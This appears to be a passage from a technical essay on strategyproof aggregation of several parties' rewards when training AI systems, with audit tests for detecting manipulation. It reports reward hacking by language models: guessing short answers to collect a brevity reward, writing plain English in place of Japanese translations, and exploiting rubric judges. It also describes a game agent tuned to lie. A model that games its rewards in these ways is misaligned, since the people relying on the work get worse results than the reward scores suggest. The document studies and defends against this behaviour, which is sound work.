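Kleine Buening and colleagues asked how much a system must give up to be strategyproof when it learns from people's comparisons and can't charge them. They assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that a dishonest labeller picks false weights and answers every question as if those weights were true. A method is strategyproof if, whatever data the other labellers supply, a labeller can't raise the average value to them of the final policy by lying. It is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if lying can raise that value by at most $\varepsilon$.

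Their simplest example of a profitable lie has two labellers and two features. One labeller cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. Answer $a$ has half a unit of each feature, and answer $b$ has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. With honest reports, the totals are 1 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$. If the first labeller claims to dislike the second feature as strongly as they like the first, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, so the system gives answer $b$ and that labeller's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The invented taste for verse described earlier extends this lie to a feature that nobody values, which lets a single labeller ruin the policy for everyone.

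Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ labellers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total in the worst case. For example, ten labellers might each have a different favourite answer worth 1 and share a second choice worth 0.99, with all other answers worth nothing. The shared choice totals 9.9, while each favourite totals 1. By Gibbard's theorem on lotteries, a strategyproof method must be a mixture of dictatorships, which take somebody's favourite, and rules that can only choose between two fixed answers. If the shared choice could be any of very many answers, the two fixed ones will rarely include it.

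No strategyproof method can improve on this worst case, and random dictatorship achieves it. If no values are negative, each party gets its favourite with probability at least $1/k$, so the expected total is at least $1/k$ of the best possible total. In the three-stakeholder example, the expected total is 81 per cent of the best, far above the guaranteed third. The theorem covers only the worst case, so a builder still has to measure how a strategyproof system performs on real decisions.

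To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's own comparisons, with a margin of error. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed answers most probable.)
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights. Because of the margins of error, this gives a range of possible medians.
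3. Judge each policy by its value under the least favourable medians in that range, and choose the policy that does best.

The method assumes that the average features the system can produce fill a box. If answers vary in length and formality, for example, the system must be able to combine any achievable length with any achievable formality. The best policy then takes each feature to its upper limit if its weight is positive and to its lower limit if its weight is negative. Each feature becomes a vote between two options, and the median weight is positive when most labellers' weights are. A labeller who already prefers long answers can't add to that vote by exaggerating the preference.

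The three actions in the running example don't form a box, because taking $x$ rules out taking $y$. Suppose B valued $z$ at 6.2 instead of 4, and C valued $y$ at 6.5 instead of 5. The median scores would be 2 for $x$, 6.5 for $y$ and 6.2 for $z$, so a median rule would choose $y$. If C then reported 0 for $y$, the median for $y$ would fall to 6 and the rule would choose $z$, which C prefers.

Even with a box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can move a median in the wrong direction. The most a labeller can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller. This maximum also depends on how well those comparisons cover every policy the system might adopt, not just the best one, since a misreport could lead the system to any of them.

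The loss in total value has two parts. One comes from estimation error and grows with $k/\sqrt{n}$, so doubling the number of labellers requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the bound the same. The other comes from using medians instead of averages, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say that it vanishes as the number of labellers grows. That holds if opinions are spread symmetrically, but their argument doesn't work for lopsided ones. If 60 per cent of people value a feature at 1 and 40 per cent at −4, the average is −1, but the median stays near 1 however many people the builder asks, so the system would keep maximising a feature that does more harm than good.

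Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the errors in learning from comparisons and ask which rules are strategyproof when people can report their weights. For a system that faces many separate choices between two answers, they prove that a suitable vote on each choice, such as a majority vote, is strategyproof. The rule uses only which answer each person's reported weights favour, so exaggeration has no effect. Gibbard's and Hylland's theorems don't apply, because the system isn't picking one winner from a single list.

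This rule doesn't need a box of independent features, but, as with the median, a minority that cares a great deal can lose every vote to a majority that hardly cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that one model can reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship, so the system doesn't have to draw lots while running. Pooling everyone's comparisons has the same average effects if people answer with perfect consistency and each supplies the same share of the answers to every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't give a complete list of truthful rules without payments, and they note that finding one is a long-standing open problem.

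### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it needs | What it costs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke payments | Money or valuable credits, verified identities, someone neutral to receive the surplus | A calculation, or a training run, without each party; no protection against collusion | Organisations that already share a bill |
| Dynamic pivot payments | The same, plus the best policy without each party | $n$ extra policies to learn, and data on actions the system doesn't take | Long tasks with few parties and a good simulator |
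| Random dictatorship | Each party's favourite policy | Compromises, and strength of preference; 14.67 instead of 18 in the example | Low stakes, after removing dangerous actions |
| Vote budgets | A model of each party's ideal policy | Truthfulness, except in simple cases such as one state with two actions | Users who come and go and have no common scale |
| Variance voting | Components that the parties can't influence | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A robot's subgoals or moral theories |
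| Pessimistic median | Features the system can vary independently, and many comparisons from each person | Strength of preference, especially when opinions are lopsided | Many labellers with roughly symmetric opinions |
| A vote on each choice | Separate choices between two answers | Strength of preference | Many similar decisions in which no minority has much more at stake |

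## Testing whether the system stays stable when components are gamed

Payments, lotteries and median rules can reduce what a party gains by lying, but many builders won't be able to use them, and none of them keeps corrupted data or a component's own errors from affecting the choice. A builder therefore also has to find out how the system behaves once somebody does game a component. "Stable" can mean three things here, and each has its own test:

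- **Stable choice.** The arbitrator takes the same action after a small change in one component. To test this, alter one component's scores by a realistic amount and see whether the choice moves.
- **Stable reports.** The parties reach an equilibrium and stop changing what they report. To test this, simulate them. Let each party in turn switch to the report that serves it best against the others' current reports, and continue until nobody wants to change or the reports clearly won't settle.
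- **Stable learning.** The components' values settle even though the arbitrator's choices affect what they learn. To test this, train until the values stop moving, alter one component, resume training and check whether the others settle again. Then undo the change and see whether they return to their old values.

In the three-stakeholder example, the honest totals are 12 for $x$, 18 for $y$ and 14 for $z$, so $y$ leads by 4. If only one component contains errors, $y$ still wins as long as each of that component's scores is off by less than 2. If all three contain errors, $y$ still wins as long as each score is off by less than two thirds of a point. Random errors are less likely to all reduce $y$'s lead. If the errors in every score are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, $z$ overtakes $y$ about 5 per cent of the time.

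Passing these tests doesn't make a choice good. An arbitrator that ignored its components and always took $x$ would pass all three.

### Escalation without a limit

Suppose the parties can multiply their true values by any number and respond to each other in turn.

| Latest move | Multipliers (A, B, C) | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 18 | 14 | $y$ |
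| A multiplies by 3 | 3, 1, 1 | 32 | 30 | 14 | $x$ |
| C multiplies by 5 | 3, 1, 5 | 40 | 50 | 54 | $z$ |
| A multiplies by 6 | 6, 1, 5 | 70 | 68 | 54 | $x$ |
| B multiplies by 2 | 6, 2, 5 | 70 | 75 | 58 | $y$ |

After four lies the system is back at $y$, but it won't stay there, because A can get $x$ again with any multiplier above 7.25.

No set of multipliers can end this race. Suppose that no single action is everyone's favourite. Whatever the arbitrator chooses, some party $i$ then has a favourite $f$ that it isn't getting. With a multiplier of $k$, party $i$ gets $f$ if, for every other action $b$,

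$$k\,[u_i(f) - u_i(b)] \;>\; S_{-i}(b) - S_{-i}(f),$$

where $u_i$ stands for its true values and $S_{-i}$ for the sum of the other parties' current reports. The bracket is positive because $f$ is the favourite, and the right-hand side is a fixed number, so a large enough $k$ always works. (If several actions tie as favourites, the same argument gets the party one of them.) The losing party can therefore always gain by changing its report, so there is no equilibrium. Choosing multipliers at random doesn't help, since each party could still raise its own until it got its favourite almost every time, and two parties with different favourites can't both do that.

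B, the party that wants the compromise $y$, has to exaggerate too to keep it available. If A and C keep escalating while B stays honest, B's scores soon become too small to matter, and $y$ can't win on A's and C's scores alone. To beat $x$, it would need A's multiplier to be less than three quarters of C's, and to beat $z$, more than five sixths. Both conditions can't hold at once, so the choice alternates between $x$ and $z$, although $y$ has the highest true total.

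### Two equilibria under a cap

A cap on reports stops them from escalating forever. Suppose every score must lie between 0 and 10, and every component starts by reporting honestly. C can still get $z$ by reporting 0 for $y$. But A prefers $y$ to $z$, so it raises its report for $y$ from 6 to 10, and $y$ wins by 17 to 14. Neither A nor C can now get a better outcome by changing its reports, and B already has its favourite, so the reports stop changing.

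The parties can settle in more than one place, however:

| | A reports | B reports | C reports | Totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good equilibrium | 10, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 10 | 10, 30, 10 | $y$ |
| Bad equilibrium | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 30, 0, 0 | $x$ |

In the good equilibrium, A can lower $y$'s total only to 20, so it can't make $x$ win, and C can't make $z$ win for the same reason. In the bad equilibrium, B gets 0 and C gets 2, but neither can change the outcome alone. If B switched to 0, 10, 10, $x$ would still win by 20 to 10. B and C could change the outcome together, for example by both reporting 0, 10, 0.

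In the bad equilibrium, B gives full marks to the action it likes least, which can never help B. Suppose instead that each party gives its favourite 10 and its least favourite 0. Let $p$ and $r$ be A's and C's reports for $y$, and $q$ be B's report for $z$. The totals are then 10 for $x$, $10+p+r$ for $y$ and $10+q$ for $z$. If $z$ wins or ties with $y$, B can get a better result by lowering $q$, or A can by raising $p$. If all three tie, A gets 5.33 on average and can get 6 by raising $p$. Therefore, $y$ wins in every equilibrium without random reports.

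A builder can't assume that parties reason this carefully, especially if their components start from copied default settings. The builder should run the simulation from several sets of starting reports, including strange ones, because a system that reaches $y$ from honest reports may still get stuck at $x$ from others.

### Strong newcomers and copies

A party that can add a new component doesn't need to change an existing one. In his 1997 thesis, Humphrys considered a creature that acquires new components during its life. He warned that a program generating them at random might produce one with very large differences between its rewards, which would immediately take over the whole creature. The program might later produce an even stronger one, so he expected an arms race to continue throughout the creature's life.

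Humphrys was writing about his own method, which selects the action that scores highest for the component with the most to lose. Taking control is harder when values are summed. Suppose a new component's highest-scoring action would lower the scores of ten other components by 1 point each. Under his method, that action is selected if the new component has more than 1 point at stake, whereas under summing it needs more than 10. This higher threshold gives little protection if the new component's programmer can choose the scale of its scores.

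He didn't test the idea, and he thought the problem was less serious in engineering than in biology, because an engineer can restore a backup. He expected it to matter more for a robot that formed new goals unsupervised over long periods.

Copying a component to gain influence is harder to detect, because an auditor who inspected each copy would find nothing wrong with it. Three honest copies of A's component add up to 30, 18 and 0, the same as if A had tripled its values, so $x$ wins by 32 to 30.

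Limits on individual components don't prevent this. With range normalisation, four copies of A are enough for $x$ to win, by 4.00 to $y$'s 3.775. Under the cap of 10, only two copies are enough if each gives scores of 10, 0, 0, because $x$ then wins with 22. A median rule can be even more vulnerable, because with three copies of A alongside B and C, the median of the five scores is always A's score.

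The builder should therefore fix a total weight for each stakeholder and divide it among that stakeholder's components, so that adding one doesn't add influence. Someone other than the stakeholder should have to approve new components. Duplicates can also arise by accident, for instance when separate rewards for brevity, low cost and little repetition all favour short answers. Components whose scores nearly always rise and fall together are worth checking, although they may only reflect two people wanting the same thing.

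### How one misreport changes honest components

A misreport can change what honest on-policy components learn, just as a change of weights can, and the effect may outlast the lie.

Take again the version of the example in which $y$ leads to a second choice between $p$ (worth 6 to A), $q$ (worth 7 to B) and $r$ (worth 5 to C). Suppose the only alternative to $y$ is an action $u$, which gives B 3.5, C 3 and A nothing. The components score $y$ as follows:

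| | A | B | C | Total for $y$ | Total for $u$ | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 6.5 | $y$, then $q$ |
| A doubles its rewards | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6.5 | $y$, then $p$ |
| A's scale is corrected | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6.5 | $u$ |

By lying, A gets 6 instead of nothing, while B's score for $y$ falls to 0.

After A's scale is corrected, B's component still predicts that $p$ will follow $y$, so the system takes $u$. It therefore gets no new experience from which B's component could learn that $q$ would follow $y$ again. Unless the system occasionally tries $y$, or relearns from stored experience using the arbitrator's new preferences, it can keep taking $u$ indefinitely, leaving the true total at 6.5 instead of 7.

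Convergence is not evidence that the parties reported honestly. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) prove in *Strategy Masking* that a learning rule like drQ also converges when the components have fixed weights. If a dishonest party chose one of those weights, the system converges just as reliably, but to the best policy for the distorted total. The theorem doesn't cover weights that keep changing, so the components may not converge if parties adjust their reports during training. It also doesn't cover the separate value of a component whose weight is zero.

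No published experiment seems to have measured how far one party's misreport shifts the values that honest components learn. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) provide the closest evidence in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where they changed one component's weight during training. Their simulated two-legged robot had to cross an obstacle course, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling.

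A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks. Early in training, the penalty for falling dominated the robot's decisions, so it stood still, and the component for forward movement learned to predict values near zero. MacGlashan and colleagues then started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten trials, robots trained this way moved forward significantly more in the first 200,000 training updates. The weight on one component thus affected whether another had useful experience to learn from. But the researchers chose that weight openly to help learning, so the experiment doesn't show what a party could achieve by lying.

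### Why a maximising policy finds errors

Even when every party is honest, choosing the highest total favours overestimated actions, and a small calculation shows how strongly. Suppose every available action is truly worth 18. Each of the three components makes an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so the error in the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. The estimates are right on average, but the chosen action's estimate isn't:

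| Number of actions | Average overestimate for the chosen action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 6.7 |

A large number of worse actions can therefore overcome a large margin in true value. Among 10,000 actions truly worth 12 each, the highest estimate averages about 18.7, which is more than $y$ is worth. A language model that can write many thousands of different answers has the same problem.

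The least reliable component contributes most of the overestimate. If B's errors have a standard deviation of 3 and the others' stay at 1, the average overestimate with 100 actions is 8.3 points, of which B contributes 6.8. A component trained on few examples can therefore gain influence just because it is less accurate.

Experience corrects some of these errors. If a component overestimates an action, the system takes the action, and the component's estimate is corrected when the reward is lower than predicted. This correction doesn't help when the reward itself is wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on language models that judge answers against a rubric, or list of criteria, treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but a consistent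 bias, such as extra credit for length, rewards the model being trained every time it writes a long answer.

If a reward is biased, training produces more of whatever the bias favours. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models' rewards with the results of a more reliable check, before and after training. In settings where training created new faults, answers whose reward had risen were more likely than other answers to fail that check.

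One partial remedy for estimation errors is to train two networks and use the lower estimate. With several components, one can choose the lower estimate for each component separately or compare the totals. Suppose one network scores an action at 10, 4 and 5, a total of 19, and the other scores it at 7, 8 and 6, a total of 21. Taking the lower score for each component gives 7, 4 and 5, a total of 16, which is below both networks' totals. MacGlashan and colleagues instead take all the scores from the network with the lower total, here 19, because the policy maximises the total. The simpler method of taking the minimum for each component performed significantly worse over their eight simulated tasks.

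### Experiments with several rewards

Recent experiments on language models have tested this kind of pressure on several rewards at once. Most of them add up rewards during training rather than learned values at each decision, but the sum creates a similar incentive to pursue whichever reward is easiest to raise.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO optimizes a sum of uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the reward that varies more.

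Ichihara and colleagues then trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it scored 0.99 for readability by writing simple English with no Japanese characters. A language model not used in training chose its translations over the untrained model's only 35.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers standardised each reward separately, that figure rose to 68.8 per cent. GRPO did less harm to the two other models tested on Japanese. Both still beat their untrained versions in the same comparison, though their accuracy scores also fell.

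Normalisation doesn't work in every case, however. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for solving hard mathematics problems and for keeping answers under 200 tokens. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. "Solved" means that at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Training reward | Problems solved | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
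| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness plus 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Each reward standardised separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With each of the three sums, the model stopped reasoning and guessed. Its combined reward went up, and every reward was measured correctly.

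Li and colleagues prove that treating the rewards equally leads to this result in a simplified model where the secondary reward is easier to earn. Suppose one way of answering is always short and is correct 10 per cent of the time, while another is short 10 per cent of the time and correct 91 per cent of the time. Neither reward is in error, but the trade-off between them is badly chosen, so the short guesses earn a total of 1.10 on average and the careful answers earn 1.01.

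With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the careful answers would earn 0.83 and the guesses 0.19. The lower weight on brevity still doesn't solve the problem, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group of answers. On a hard problem, all eight answers in a group may be wrong and only one of them short. The short answer's advantage is then about 2.5 whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 1, so lowering the weight has no effect on the very problems where it matters most that the model keeps trying.

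A second test rewarded negative final answers, which were correct for only about 5 per cent of the problems. With a weight of 0.1 on this faulty reward, the 4-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6 per cent, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 4.0 per cent and gave negative answers almost every time. A weight that looks safe on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

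The version that worked best gives no credit for brevity unless the answer is correct, much like the conditional reward that Liu and colleagues tested. This approach needs one reward that clearly comes first, as correctness does here. If a builder put A first, B's and C's values would count only when A was satisfied. The secondary rewards in these experiments were also artificial, so the results don't show how often such collapses happen in commercial training.

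*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, reports a similar failure in a more ordinary setting. An agent was trained on a weighted sum of five rewards. One rewarded correct answers, and the others covered matters such as the cost of its actions and whether they were valid. Around step 1,302, the measures of good behaviour were still improving, but accuracy had begun to fall. A builder who watched only the total would have thought training was going well. This was a single run, so the step number has no wider meaning.

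### An audit

An auditor can start with a log of decisions and four calculations that need no retraining: the margin, a rerun of the choice without each component, the range of multipliers that leaves the choice unchanged, and each component's influence. For the three-stakeholder example the margin is 4, and the other results are:

| | Choice without this component | Multipliers that keep $y$ | Influence | Most the party can gain by lying |
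|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $z$ | 0.33 to 2.5 | 0.46 | 4 |
| B | $x$ | Above 0.14 | 0.39 | 0 |
| C | $y$ | Below 1.8 | 0.16 | 5 |

**Margins** show how large an error can be before it changes the choice. The auditor should compare each margin with the component's usual error, which is the difference between the rewards it predicts and those it later receives. A margin of 4 is ample if that error is half a point but too small if it is 5.

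**Leave-one-out runs** show which components the choice depends on. Here they are A's and B's, so the auditor should check the data behind those two first. Removing C's component doesn't change the choice, even though C has the most to gain by lying, so a leave-one-out run can't rule out manipulation by a party.

**Rescaling** shows how much the choice depends on units. C's upper limit of 1.8 is the tightest, so a fairly small exaggeration of C's values would be enough to change the choice. Keane and colleagues ran this kind of test on an agent that plays Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their cards. They trained the agent only to win, but also learned a separate value for successful lies. After training, they varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and ran 5,000 games at each setting. Negative weights almost eliminated lying and hardly affected the win rate. At a weight of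 1 the agent lied up to 70 per cent of the time, and it won less often as the weight rose. An auditor who had tried only negative weights would have concluded that this component didn't matter much.

**Influence** measures how much a component affects the policy at present. MacGlashan and colleagues define it as the distance between the best action with the component and the best action without it. For actions that vary continuously, such as the force on a robot's joints, they approximate this by how far one small improvement to the action would change:

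$$I_i(s) = \kappa\,\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\rVert.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the action the policy currently prefers, $Q$ is the weighted total, $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, and $\kappa$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_a$ gives the direction in which the total rises fastest as the action changes. Dividing each component's influence by the sum of all the influences gives its share.

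A component that gives every action about the same score has almost no influence, even if that score is high. For separate actions such as $x$, $y$ and $z$, MacGlashan and colleagues suggest comparing action probabilities instead. The table gives influence figures calculated this way for a MAVIS-type system with the earlier settings. Each figure is the total probability that shifts between actions when the component is removed.

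In a simulated spacecraft landing, the influence of the crash penalty started high and then fell, while several other components never had much influence. An auditor can look for similar changes, such as a sudden rise after somebody edits a component. The gradient version of influence can mislead at an exact optimum, because the weighted gradients cancel out there. If there are only two components, each gets a share of one half, however much one of them matters. Influence also measures only a component's current effect, so C's low figure doesn't show how easily C could change the result.

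The remaining tests require training or outside judgement:

| Test | Warning sign | What it suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train briefly on each component alone | The model changes far more than it does for the others | The component is easy to exploit | Two components that cause trouble only together |
| Compare predicted with received rewards | A component regularly receives less than it predicted | Overestimated values or an illusion of control | A reward that is itself wrong |
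| Score results with a second, stronger judge | The training score rises and the second score falls | The model is exploiting the first judge | Faults that both judges share |
| Judge results without using the components | Judges prefer the untrained system | The components leave out something important | Harm to people whom the judges don't represent |

Li and colleagues used the first of these to decide which reward to trust. After 300 training steps on one reward at a time, each secondary reward had moved the Qwen models between 2.8 and 23 times further from their starting point than correctness had. The second judge comes from *Rubric Dropout* (2026). Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* grades the same answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another family of models, and counts the criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. This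 is a sound way to detect gaming, but the paper's remedy, which leaves out criteria at random during training, didn't prevent a severe loss of correctness when Li and colleagues tried it with three rewards.

A stronger judge with the same list of criteria may still miss what the list omits. In a medical test, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges of the same quality without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. For a system that serves A, B and C, the equivalent check is to ask all three, and anyone else the choice affects, what they think of the outcomes.

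The auditor should run the rescaling and leave-one-out tests again after retraining. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values describe only the current policy, so they can't be used to predict what the system will do once it has adapted to new weights. Any difference between the results before and after retraining shows how strongly the components affect each other through learning. Before altering anything, the auditor should save a copy of every component and the weights, since correcting a false score may not restore what the components that weren't gamed had learned.
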